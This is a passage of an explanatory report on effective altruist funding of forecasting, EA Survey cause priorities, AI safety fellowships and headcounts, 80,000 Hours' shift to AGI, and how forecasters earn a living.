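Much less went to forecasts that someone could use for a particular decision. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, and the Swift Centre, a smaller forecasting group, together received about $773,000. The institute and Metaculus also produce forecasts, so the full amount is higher, but most of the money went to research, platforms and software.

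Open Philanthropy counted some of its forecasting money as work on AI risk rather than forecasting. This included its funding for the institute's expert panel, which predicts AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects, and its contract with Hypermind, another forecasting platform. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* lists subjects such as supercomputers, benchmarks and the financial effects of AI.

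The research group Epoch AI is harder to classify. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records that it received $4,132,488 over two years from February 2025 to study trends in machine learning and help forecast advanced AI. Open Philanthropy filed that under AI risk too. Counting Epoch as a forecasting organisation makes the forecasting total noticeably larger.

### Two totals from the EA Forum

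Effective altruists argued about this money on the EA Forum in 2026. One author, who had been the top-ranked trader on Manifold for about a year, wrote that EA sources had spent "near $100M" on forecasting.

The public grant records support about half of that. The table contains $1.9 million that Open Philanthropy filed under AI risk or animal welfare, which brings Open Philanthropy's total from $44 million to about $46 million. A 2025 grant to Epoch raises the total to $50 million. The other half would have to come from Epoch's earlier funding, grants made after the $44 million count, and other donors such as the Future Fund. The author also counts investments in Manifold, which investors may recover at a profit.

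Some of his figures for individual organisations seem too high. He says Sage received millions, but Open Philanthropy's *Sage — Software Tools for Forecasting* describes a grant of $550,000. He also says "millions" for Good Judgment and the Swift Centre, whose known grants from Open Philanthropy total less than $1 million combined. Other donors could account for the difference. His "millions of dollars per year" for Metaculus is about right, at least up to its 2024 grant.

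A commenter gave a second figure, $15.9 million for the Forecasting Fund's grants in 2025, which is plausible. The institute's $10.08 million dates from that February, and FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, received $356,000 in May. The other $5.5 million or so would have gone to grants whose dates or amounts aren't public.

If the figure is right, forecasting received at most 1.6% of the more than $1 billion that Berger reported for all of Coefficient's causes in 2025. The year was also unusual, because nearly two-thirds of the forecasting money was one award that had to last three years. Counting only a third of that award lowers the year's forecasting total to about $9.2 million. The former trader's claim that forecasting receives tens of millions every year therefore looks too high, unless other donors give much more than anyone has documented.

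### Forecasting as AI work

Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. The former trader was glad that the forecasting fund had closed but expected at least $5 million of such grants in 2026 or 2027.

The main change is that forecasting proposals now have to compete with safety research and policy work in the AI fund. Two years earlier, Lifland had judged forecasting less valuable than those alternatives. The Forecasting Fund could compare a new scoring method with a new platform and support the better one. One forum commenter welcomed the change, expecting the remaining grants to be more useful if they had to meet the same criteria as everything else in the fund.

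The change affects the Forecasting Research Institute less than it seems to. Its chief executive wrote on the forum that most of its funding had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting. He broadly accepted the comparison with other AI grants, and suggested that funders treat "AI measurement" as a separate field alongside safety research and governance. In a sense, forecasting has returned to the AI staff who handled it before Tereick arrived.

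Forecasts on other subjects now need a buyer in another fund. Longterm Wiki's *Swift Centre — Alternative Protein Forecasting* shows that this can work. Open Philanthropy's animal welfare staff wanted to know how alternatives to meat would develop, so they paid for forecasts from their own budget. Such a contract also makes clear who will use the forecasts.

General tools will probably have the most trouble getting funded. If five funds would each use a forecasting platform a little, none of them may want to pay for it alone. A forum commenter asked whom the head of a charity outside AI would approach with a forecasting question. Some charities may have useful questions that nobody has tried to forecast, and without a fund for the whole field, it is less clear who would look for those questions.

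### A tool in search of a problem

The former trader compared forecasting to blockchain because enthusiasts of both start with a tool and then look for a use for it. He thought people should start with the problem and see which tools help solve it. He also pointed out that he would gain status if people considered forecasting important, so he was arguing against his own interest.

He did not object to the early grants, because funders who accept many failures in the hope of a few big successes may reasonably try a strange idea. But they have to stop if no success appears, and he thought forecasting had received enough money and time to show results. He guessed that EA and the rationalist community had spent thousands of person-years on it.

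He said that animal charities can point to hundreds of millions of cage-free hens, the Against Malaria Foundation to about 200,000 lives saved, and AI policy groups to laws that passed or nearly did. But he knew of no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something effective altruists care about.

But he holds forecasting to a stricter standard than AI policy. A law on AI is only a step towards reducing harm, and a bill that nearly passed is barely a step at all. If he counts these as results, he should also count a government decision that relied on a forecast. His comparison with malaria nets is fairer, but most work on AI risk would also fall short of that standard.

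He also thought that funders who believed in forecasting would pay teams of forecasters to answer important questions, or add money to markets on those questions to give traders a reason to research them. Instead, they had paid for platforms and tools. The grant records largely support this. Some of this spending is also less necessary now that the commercial prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars, though he says much of their trading is on basketball players and the price of bitcoin over the next five minutes.

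He thinks the grants continued because forecasting became part of EA and rationalist culture, much like living in group houses. In his view, it is an enjoyable game for people who like to be right when others are wrong. A trader who moves the price on an AI question from 57% to 53% can feel that she has improved the world's knowledge, even though nobody will use the number. He was happy for people to keep forecasting for fun, as long as charitable money didn't pay for it.

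His explanation fits Lifland's account of his own habit. But it can't be the full explanation, because Open Philanthropy was paying for Tetlock's research before Manifold existed, and the grants followed results from a forecasting tournament. Forecasting could also be useful even if it became popular for bad reasons.

### The institute's reply

The institute's chief executive agreed with many of these concerns and said its results still fell far short of his hopes. He wrote that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that his team had not yet identified which forecasters people should trust. But he thought the critic had missed much of the benefit.

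He said the institute has informed AI companies' rules for handling dangerous capabilities, advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at American and British agencies. He could not share most of the details. He also mentioned presentations to the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, and to Britain's technology ministry.

His second argument was that if AI forecasts already influence people's lives and donors' budgets, someone should collect them carefully and check them against events. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses AI timelines in its advice, and many people have chosen jobs because they expect advanced AI soon. Governments may also spend billions of dollars on the economic effects of AI, and a record of what economists and AI researchers predicted would help officials decide whom to believe.

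He thought critics should compare the institute with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data. Their benefits are spread over many readers, so they too struggle to prove that they changed anything. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the institute is good value. He was himself disappointed by most attempts to measure what think tanks achieve.

He also distinguished his institute's work from prediction markets. Officials often want to know how much a safety rule would reduce a risk, and there is no good way to answer such questions with a market. Markets also give traders little reason to study unlikely or distant events, and some reason to hide what they know. The institute can pay experts to answer and explain their answers. It hopes AI will soon make this process more than a hundred times cheaper and let officials base forecasts on confidential documents.

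The former trader replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. That is a good reason to want outside evidence, but it doesn't make any particular claim false, and most people who know the details of this work were paid to do it.

Another commenter wrote that the reply contained little besides the parts about AI, and objected that its author took the benefits for granted. A forecast can influence a policy and make it worse, so influence alone doesn't show that the forecast helped.

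The chief executive answered that he had described the confidential cases to the institute's funders and let the funders judge the value of those cases. Funders can ask better questions than the public. But Coefficient had been funding the institute since before it opened, and would have to admit its own mistake if the work turned out to be useless. A reviewer with no stake in the result could read the confidential files and publish only a verdict, but there is no public sign that anyone has done this.

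### What would count as evidence

A forecast is worth paying for if it improves a decision by more than it costs. Suppose a foundation is about to give away $10 million and can buy relevant forecasts for $100,000. If there is a 5% chance that they change its choice, and the new choice would do 20% more good, the forecasts are worth 0.05 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $100,000, which is exactly what they cost. If the chance is 1%, they are worth $20,000, and the foundation would do better to give the $100,000 to its grantees.

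Convincing evidence would name a decision and show that the people responsible saw the forecast before deciding. It would also give some reason to think that they would otherwise have chosen differently, and that the choice they made was better. Citations suggest only that people read the work. Accuracy matters because wrong forecasts can mislead, but an accurate forecast is useless to someone who would have done the same thing anyway. Tereick's team gave the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, a big change that gives most people no reason to act differently.

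The best public case is a funding decision at Open Philanthropy itself. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks explained little of their disagreement about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy then invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its public explanation. It told the institute that the tournament had played a role in the decision.

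This case meets the first two conditions, and the funder's statement is some evidence for the third. But nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy would have done nothing without the tournament, and other people were also complaining about benchmarks. It is even less clear whether the decision reduced any risk.

The case is also rather circular, because Open Philanthropy was influenced by an institute it was already funding and spent some of the resulting money on forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments* describes a grant of $532,400 to compare AI systems with human forecasters, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark* describes one of $100,000 to test how well AI systems forecast. Both grants came from a call for AI benchmarks, apparently the same one.

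Other public cases come from the Covid pandemic. The government of El Paso, Texas, reportedly found Metaculus's predictions useful, and a Metaculus tournament supported decisions at Virginia's health department. Both were public bodies with urgent decisions to make, so these cases are better evidence of outside demand. But the short accounts that forecasters share don't show which decisions changed.

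Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment $231,000 for a review of the risk from power-seeking AI, the subject of Carlsmith's report. The review was a chance for superforecasters to test an estimate that mattered to Open Philanthropy's budget. The result didn't seem very useful to Lifland, though he thought reviewers who knew more about AI might do better.

Timelines have the clearest influence but the weakest connection to the Forecasting Fund. Karnofsky said that his 10% estimate raised AI's priority at Open Philanthropy, the kind of statement that is missing elsewhere. But he made that estimate himself after talking to friends, without using a tournament or a platform. When a forum user pointed to other influential reports on AI, someone on the forecasting programme leaned towards not calling them forecasting, though Cotra's biological anchors might be an exception. The influence of timelines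 shows that funders act on probabilities, but it is little evidence of whether spending $11 million on the Metaculus platform gave funders better ones.

A harder test of forecasting's value is whether anyone acts on forecasts they dislike. Superforecasters have generally been less worried about existential risk than effective altruists are. In 2024 a commenter asked whether this had changed how EA spent its money, and thought it very unlikely. Funders can have good reasons to disagree with superforecasters, especially about AI. But they are paying for reassurance if they follow the forecasts that support their plans and explain away the rest.

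A researcher with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested a way to estimate the value of the secret cases. She and her colleagues could list the organisations interested in forecasts, whose budgets she put at more than $100 billion a year in total, then estimate what share of that money forecasts inform and how much better it is spent as a result. If forecasts informed 1% of $100 billion and made that share 1% more effective, they would be worth $10 million a year. If both figures were 0.1%, the forecasts would be worth $100,000 a year. The former trader distrusted any calculation that multiplies a tiny percentage by a huge number. She replied that an organisation can track the share of its budget that forecasts inform, though she also thought most interested organisations would do nothing substantial with the forecasts.

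An experiment would be more convincing than such a calculation. A large funder could commission forecasts for a hundred pending grants, show them to its staff in a random half of the cases, and count how often the decisions differ. This count would be quick and cost little compared with $44 million, though judging whether the decisions were better would take years. The researcher knew of no randomised trial that had measured the effect of forecasts on decisions, and was working on one herself.

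## Surveys and job counts: who works on AI risk

Grant records show who pays for work on AI risk but contain little about the people who do it. Rethink Priorities, a research group, regularly surveys effective altruists about the causes they favour, though the survey reaches only people who choose to answer it. One count, which is partly guesswork, put the field at about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025.

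### Which causes effective altruists favour

Anyone can take the EA Survey. In *Please take the EA Survey 2024*, the organisers invited responses from people engaged with the community "however loosely" and encouraged them to share the link. For each cause, respondents choose one of five answers about how much of the available resources it should get, from none to "top priority".

Survey respondents rate each cause separately, so one person can have several top priorities. In *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 278 of the 1,687 people who named a top priority named more than one. The number of people who put AI in the highest category therefore includes some who also put another cause there.

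In 2015 global poverty was clearly the leading cause. AI risk has since caught up with it:

| Edition | People who answered | Highest-rated causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,687 named a top priority | Global poverty, then climate change, then AI risk |
| 2022 | About 3,000 | Global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity |
| 2024 | About 1,850 | AI risk level with global health and poverty, then biosecurity and animal welfare |

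In the 2024 EA Survey, the latest with published results on causes, 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty, 21% for animal welfare and 15% for biosecurity. AI risk and animal welfare were the only causes whose average ratings had risen since 2022, the year covered by *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that respondents were divided on climate change, with over a third rating it near the top and a similar share saying it should get little or nothing.

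Respondents to the 2024 survey also said how they would divide EA's resources among broad groups of causes. On average they gave 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes (which included global catastrophic risks) and 24% to helping animals. So although AI risk shared first place that year, the average respondent would have spent most of the movement's resources on other causes.

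Respondents who said they were highly engaged with EA gave 39% to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among the less engaged. The gap was wider for near-term help to people: the highly engaged gave it 30% and the less engaged 46%, partly because the highly engaged also gave more to animals.

People who rated AI risk highly also tended to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most, and to disagree that EA should defer to mainstream experts. One reader of the results pointed out that people who expect advanced AI within ten years don't need longtermism to worry about it, but in the survey, concern about AI and longtermism still usually went together.

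### Why involvement and concern about AI rise together

The link between engagement and AI was already visible in the 2020 survey, in which Moss and Schmiess found that more engaged respondents were more supportive of longtermist causes. The link could have several explanations, which are hard to separate with a survey taken once every year or two.

In the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had switched their main cause since joining the community. Of those who switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. This fits the shift from poverty to existential risk that MacAskill described in 2012.

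Concern about AI may also make people more involved in effective altruism, because the movement offers courses, grants and colleagues to those who want to work on AI risk. Someone who wants to fight malaria has less reason to take part, since they can give to a charity that GiveWell recommends without ever meeting another effective altruist.

Members who dislike the focus on AI may also drift away. If 300 of 1,000 survey respondents call AI a top priority and 250 of the others leave before the next survey, the share rises from 30% to 40% without anybody changing their mind. There is some evidence that people were leaving. In a winter 2023–24 survey summarised by Longterm Wiki, 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year, and complaints included too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. The number of people who rated causes fell by more than a third between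 the 2022 and 2024 editions.

Because the sample was smaller, some of the rise in AI's rating could come from a change in who answered. The smaller sample doesn't prove that the movement shrank, since people may just have been tired of surveys. Li, McCurdy and colleagues reported in *CEA is growing again* that 25% more people engaged with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025.

There is no full list of effective altruists, so researchers can't check how well survey respondents represent them. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* warns that many people don't respond and that response rates probably differ between groups. Highly engaged members are more likely to see the survey link and respond, so the overall figures probably overstate the movement's enthusiasm for AI. Following the same people from one survey to the next would show how many changed their minds and how many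 left.

### From student to employee

A common route into AI safety starts with a university student group. The student takes an online course, such as one of BlueDot's, then goes to a conference and perhaps talks to an adviser at 80,000 Hours. She then applies for a funded fellowship, in which junior researchers spend a few months on a project with an experienced mentor. MATS is the best known of these. If her project goes well, she applies for jobs with research groups or AI companies.

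Personal contact helps people get involved in effective altruism. When an earlier EA Survey asked respondents what had helped them get involved, they most often chose contact with other effective altruists, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups.

Most applicants fail at the fellowship stage. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a lower rate than Ivy League universities. But candidates can apply to several, and someone with an independent 3% chance at each of six programmes would have about a 17% chance of getting into at least one. Reviewers at popular programmes have thousands of applications and little time for each, so luck probably decides many close cases. Despite the number of applicants, some programmes take fewer people than they have room for.

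MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. These figures don't measure the programme's effect, because it selects talented people who already want to do this work, and many of them would have entered the field without it.

In a hypothetical example, a fellowship costs $40,000 per person and takes 100 people, of whom 80 later work in the field. That is $50,000 for each person who enters the field. If 60 of the 80 would have entered the field anyway, the programme added only 20 researchers, at $200,000 each. A less selective programme might have a much lower placement rate and still add more people, because fewer of its fellows would have entered the field without help.

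MATS concluded in 2024 that it had made a significant difference to its alumni's careers. It could test this by comparing the later careers of applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected. These two groups have similar abilities and ambitions, so a big difference between them would mostly be the programme's effect. Choosing randomly among borderline candidates would be a better test, if a programme were willing to do it.

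The fellowships mostly produce junior researchers, and the field is short of people to employ and supervise them. Applications to MATS have been growing by about 80% a year, but the number of researchers it adds to the field has grown by only 25%. Organisations struggle to find senior researchers who can mentor, and people who can run an office, manage staff or recruit. Only a few dozen people worldwide decide which AI safety grants to make. An experienced manager from an ordinary business could do some of these jobs, but employers often want someone who already knows the field, and few programmes teach it to people who don't do research.

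### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in many other areas. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on AGI. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that AGI might arrive much sooner than most of the group's staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that people could still influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. The group also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to fix that first.

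80,000 Hours would keep its old articles on other problems online, and its job board would still list other jobs, though fewer of them. It would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, but it still planned to advise on subjects such as biosecurity where AI affects them. A newcomer to the movement wrote in *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that, as they understood it, about 80% of new podcasts and other material would be about AGI. The writer thought the change might be justified but was uneasy that such an important organisation had made it without asking the community.

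Many of the objections came from people who accepted that AI was important. One of them, commenting on the forum announcement, asked 80,000 Hours to start a separate organisation for AI and keep the old one going, even in a smaller form. She argued that 80,000 Hours had taken thirteen years to build a trusted name and an easy-to-find website, and that small new groups couldn't replace it quickly. She added that if transformative AI was five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics needed to do their best work now, including those who didn't believe the AI forecasts.

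A staff member replied that the group had considered a separate website and might still create one. But that would not settle what to do with the existing staff and site. Visitors to the site also couldn't tell how urgent the staff thought AI was. He conceded that the change might lose some of the traditional audience and could even reduce the group's effect on AI.

A commenter who works on global development said the announcement had barely acknowledged the downsides for people like him. He said he could no longer recommend the group to friends without adding that he disagreed with it. The chief executive apologised for the hurt and said the group's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. The commenter replied that it brought in a great many people regardless, and the survey answers about how people got involved support him.

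Another critic accused 80,000 Hours of declaring the comparison of causes finished. Arden Koehler, who works there, answered that people trying to do good have always had to choose some intermediate goal. That is fair, and GiveWell doesn't argue the case for malaria nets again every time it gives advice. But students used to go to 80,000 Hours partly for help choosing the goal.

The group has since become less sure when AGI will arrive. Its explanation referred to "AGI by 2030" until January 2026 and now refers to the next decade. It considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period a probability above 50%. A few extra years make it easier to justify slow preparation, such as a doctorate, and weaken the argument that there was no time to build a separate organisation, though they don't make AI less important.

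The decision will also affect later surveys. If 80,000 Hours now attracts mainly people already interested in AI, newcomers will rate AI higher, and its average rating will rise even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

### How many people work on AI safety

The figure of 1,100 comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Its author listed every organisation he could find and estimated how many full-time equivalents each had, counting two half-time workers as one. He looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess. He found 67 active organisations doing technical research, with an estimated 604 full-time equivalents, and 49 working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical tasks, with an estimated 500. For 2022, he had estimated a total of 400, including 300 in technical work.

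Readers quickly found both overcounts and undercounts. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The author estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 safety staff, but a commenter thought it had more than 40. Another commenter, on the EA Forum version, said the count was missing dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. The count also leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time at organisations with other aims, such as a university researcher who alternates between making models safer and making them more useful.

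The estimates for past years are even less reliable. The author assumed that every organisation had always been as big as it was in 2025, so his graph shows about 50 technical researchers in 2015, when one veteran remembers at most 30. A commenter noticed that each new version of the count raised the earlier figures, because the author kept finding people who had already been working for years. The commenter estimated that, if that continues, the true number in 2025 was 50% to 100% higher, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

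A newer count covers only companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that roughly 373 people at four AI companies focus on safety, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. Her 373 can't be added to the 1,100, because the earlier count already includes some company staff and the two may define safety work differently.

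These numbers are hard to reconcile with those for the fellowships. The 2025 analysis found that technical staff were growing by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. At those rates, the field would add fewer than 300 jobs in a year. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably finish research fellowships in 2026. If 80% of them found work in the field, as MATS alumni did, the field would need at least 1,600 new jobs.

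Some people take several fellowships, and others go to employers that the count leaves out. But even if the true number of new jobs is twice the count, there are far too few for all the fellows. Unless job growth has sped up enormously, MATS's placement rate can't be typical of the fellowships.

Job counts also don't record who is an effective altruist. About 650 respondents to the 2024 survey called AI risk a top priority, but many of them presumably work in other fields and only donate to the cause or read about it. Some people who do work on AI safety want nothing to do with the movement.

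### Moves to AI companies

Some of the people who shaped EA's work on AI now work for companies that build AI. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he liked its network partly because it was well outside his own and included people who knew about international affairs. He later joined Anthropic, which has many ties to the communities he already knew.

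Carlsmith, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on power-seeking AI, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave.

Ties like these are easier to document than beliefs. People at Anthropic, including its chief executive Dario Amodei, reject the label "effective altruist". A count of people who use the label would therefore be much smaller than a count based on old friendships, previous employers or attendance at EA conferences.

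Carlsmith's case for his move was unusual because he agreed with much of what critics say about AI companies. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He believes no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try. But he thinks the world is better with Anthropic than without it, because AI companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example of how to test for danger.

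Critics reply that a safety-minded company still speeds up the race. Carlsmith isn't sure they are wrong, but he thinks one employee can do good even at a company that does harm overall. That depends on the job. Finding a dangerous fault before release probably reduces the risk, but work that mainly makes the product more attractive to customers may increase it.

Other critics would rather have safety experts work on slowing AI development, and they doubt that anybody can do this from inside a company that profits from going faster. Carlsmith supports a global halt to superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. He argues that researchers would still need to use that time to make progress on safety, and that companies can help the cause by publishing evidence of danger.

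In an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky said that if he ran an AI company, he would pause when an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments and competitors to act or just make them laugh. He stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic.

Carlsmith found it harder to answer the objection that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. If many of the best researchers work there, they may come to think alike, and fewer people are free to criticise the company. He called this a real concern and said he was mostly just accepting that he would make it worse.

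He also negotiated some freedom to speak. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself.

The comments were mainly about money. One reader put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Much of the pay at AI companies is in shares, and another reader asked why someone who might have to judge whether Claude was safe would accept shares that could lose value if they decided it wasn't. An Anthropic employee replied that he never noticed himself thinking about his shares when he argued for costly safety measures inside the company, and a reader pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them.

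Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now. He mentioned the chance to donate, but also his own security and the possibility of raising children, and said he might give the shares up if his role changed. Refusing them would remove only one conflict of interest, because an employee without shares can still lose a salary and the respect of colleagues. But outsiders could easily have verified a refusal, unlike a promise to be impartial.

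Other researchers have concluded that they should leave. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors to the most advanced model than about safety. Carlsmith has said he would have a strong reason to leave if his job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wanted.

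## How people earn a living from prediction

Most steady jobs in forecasting are at research groups and platforms that depend on grants. Other forecasters combine income from client work, prizes, subscriptions and trading. Several start-ups now sell forecasts made by AI systems. Some figures in the table are one person's pay, and others are an organisation's income or a client's bill.

| Way of earning | Who pays | What they pay for | Published figure |
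|---|---|---|---|
| Research salary | Mostly grantmakers | Studies, expert surveys and data | $70,000 to $130,000 a year |
| Platform job | Grantmakers and investors | Questions, scoring and software | About $11.9 million in Open Philanthropy grants to Metaculus |
| Panel or consultancy | Companies, governments and charities | Probabilities with reasons | Sometimes over $10,000 per forecast |
| Tournament prizes | Organisers and sponsors | Accuracy | $5,000 for all the people in one Metaculus Cup |
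| Trading | Other traders | Nothing, they lose the bet | From losses to $1.9 million |
| Newsletter or risk monitoring | Donors and subscribers | A regular brief | $26,100 a year from subscribers |
| AI forecasting start-up | Investors, hedge funds, companies and governments | Automated forecasts | About $8 per forecast |

### Salaried research and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Research Analyst and Senior Research Analyst* advertises fully remote jobs that pay $70,000 to $130,000. Analysts turn broad subjects into questions that people can forecast, help design the surveys and write up the results as papers or policy briefs. The institute's *Strategy Fellow* advertises a job with a salary starting at $80,000, for which applicants do a paid writing trial of five to ten hours. The institute also hires part-time research assistants, who work ten or more hours a week from almost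 any country and help run tournaments. Epoch AI pays researchers $100,000 or more, according to its *Researcher / Senior Researcher* (2026).

AI companies pay far more. An analyst at the top of the institute's range would earn less than a quarter of the $550,000 that one reader of Carlsmith's post said mid-level staff at Anthropic earn. The institute's salaries depend heavily on one funder. Its largest grant from Open Philanthropy is $3.36 million a year for three years. That could cover about 25 salaries of $130,000, but the institute also has to pay the experts and forecasters who answer its questions.

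The AI Futures Project, a small research group, grew out of a blog post that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, forecasting the next five years of AI. The forecast led OpenAI to hire him a year later. Like forecasters who depend on grants, he then had to watch what he said. He could say little in public about the future while he worked there, and a promised sequel never appeared. He left in 2024 and founded the project to write the sequel, as Scott Alexander recounts on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. It became the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland joined the team, and Alexander helped with the writing as a part-time volunteer.

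Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Its staff write questions, score forecasts and test AI systems. The company has relied heavily on grants. Manifold's users trade play money, so it can't support itself on trading fees as Kalshi can. It raised money from grantmakers and investors, many of them effective altruists.

### Several jobs at once

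Good Judgment and the Swift Centre sell forecasts to clients. The firm turns a decision the client faces into precise questions. Forecasters research the questions, discuss them and revise their answers. The client gets probabilities with the reasons behind them. Such a forecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

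Forecasters don't earn much at that price. If ten of them shared a $10,000 fee and the firm kept nothing, each would get $1,000. A forecaster would need 70 such projects a year to match the lowest salary at the Forecasting Research Institute. Larger contracts pay more but also involve more work.

Forecasters therefore tend to have several employers. The fundraising post *Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025), by Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere, gives some examples from the small group they founded, also called Sentinel, which watches for signs of global catastrophes. Vidur Kapur, one of its forecasters, also forecasts for Good Judgment, the Swift Centre, RAND, a hedge fund and Samotsvety, a team that Sempere co-founded. Lisa Murillo, another Sentinel forecaster, works with three of those groups. Tolga Bilge, who also forecasts for Sentinel, works in AI policy at the campaign group ControlAI.

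The founders add that forecasters are generally better value for money when they work part-time. Those forecasters then have to earn the rest of their living elsewhere. Part-time work also means that a few people with good records do much of the field's forecasting. Five organisations may seem to offer five independent opinions when some of the same people work for all of them.

Most of these people got into paid forecasting by doing well in public competitions. Samotsvety became known by winning the CSET-Foretell contest, with a score about twice as good as the runner-up's on the measure its admirers quote. Metaculus also picks its paid Pro Forecasters from people with strong records.

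### Prizes and trading

Forecasting competitions pay little. In the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, the human entrants shared $5,000 according to their points. Even if only the best fifty had shared it equally, each would have got $100. Developers of AI forecasters can win more. Metaculus (2026) offers $175,000 a year in its tournaments for bots, but in the spring tournament, 111 bots from outside the company competed for $50,000, or about $450 per bot.

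Trading has no fixed prize, and a good trader needs no employer or grant. Suppose a trader has $20,000 and each bet ties up her money for about two months, so she turns it over six times a year. If she makes 5% each time after fees and losing bets, and takes out her profits, she earns 6 × 5% × $20,000, or $6,000 a year. To earn $70,000 at the same rate, she would need about $233,000. Her rate of return would probably fall before she was betting that much, because large bets would move the price against her.

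The former top-ranked Manifold trader who criticised forecasting grants reports winnings in the middle five figures from real-money markets. If he made $50,000 over two years, he earned $25,000 a year, well below an analyst's starting salary. He was also one of the best traders, and people who lose money are less likely to write about it, so published winnings overstate what a newcomer can expect.

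Theo Summer, a co-founder of the start-up Preseen, used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Hindustan Times calls it the sixth-best return in the site's history. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that when Alexander asked Summer whether he could do it again, he said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. FutureSearch, another start-up, had an AI that made 6% on $100,000, or $6,000, in about three months over the summer. The trader in the illustration makes the same amount in a year with a fifth of the capital.

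### Nuño Sempere and the cost of one big funder

Sempere has tried most of these ways of earning a living. He wrote a newsletter about forecasting, led forecasting teams, advised AI companies and co-founded Sentinel. His newsletter covered the organisations that funded his field, which made it awkward to write.

In January 2023, just after the FTX Future Fund collapsed, Sempere summed up the situation as "no FTX forecasting money ever again". Open Philanthropy was now the main possible funder. In March he paused the newsletter, explaining that it was tricky, that he wasn't paid enough and that he didn't "want to antagonize Open Philanthropy prematurely". He resumed it a year later and turned paid subscriptions back on.

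By then he was also starting Sentinel. It began with $10,000 in March 2024 and received another $85,000 in July from a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024). Sempere and Sur asked for about $346,000 for its first full year, including $65,000 for each of the two founders, which is less than the Forecasting Research Institute offers a new analyst.

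Sentinel had reached about $300,000 a year by November 2025. It paid five part-time forecasters roughly $85,000 in total, or $17,000 each. They accepted less than the market rate because they believed in the work. Sentinel had also hired a junior developer in Latin America for $3,000 a month.

Its main product is a weekly brief on events that might turn into catastrophes. The number of subscribers grew from 552 to 3,936 in a year, and 39 of them paid $26,100 in total, or about $670 each, although everything was free to read. rai and NunoSempere count this as proof that readers value the brief. They are probably right, but the money covered less than a third of the forecasters' pay and about 9% of the budget, so donors had to supply nearly all the rest.

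Donors who fund work on catastrophic risk also compare estimates of how much each group would reduce that risk, which no subscriber to a news brief would ask for. Sentinel's founders told donors that the group, if fully funded, would reduce existential risk by about 0.035 percentage points, and that the true figure could be ten times lower or three times higher. They admitted that the estimate might be too optimistic because it was their own. A small forecasting group therefore has to argue well for its own importance as well as forecast well.

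In April 2026, a few weeks after Coefficient closed its Forecasting Fund, Sempere learned that a grant connected to his newsletter would not continue. He wrote that he felt "a bit more free to speak now". He shared his opinion of the funder's forecasting grants only with paying subscribers, in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (Sempere, 2026).

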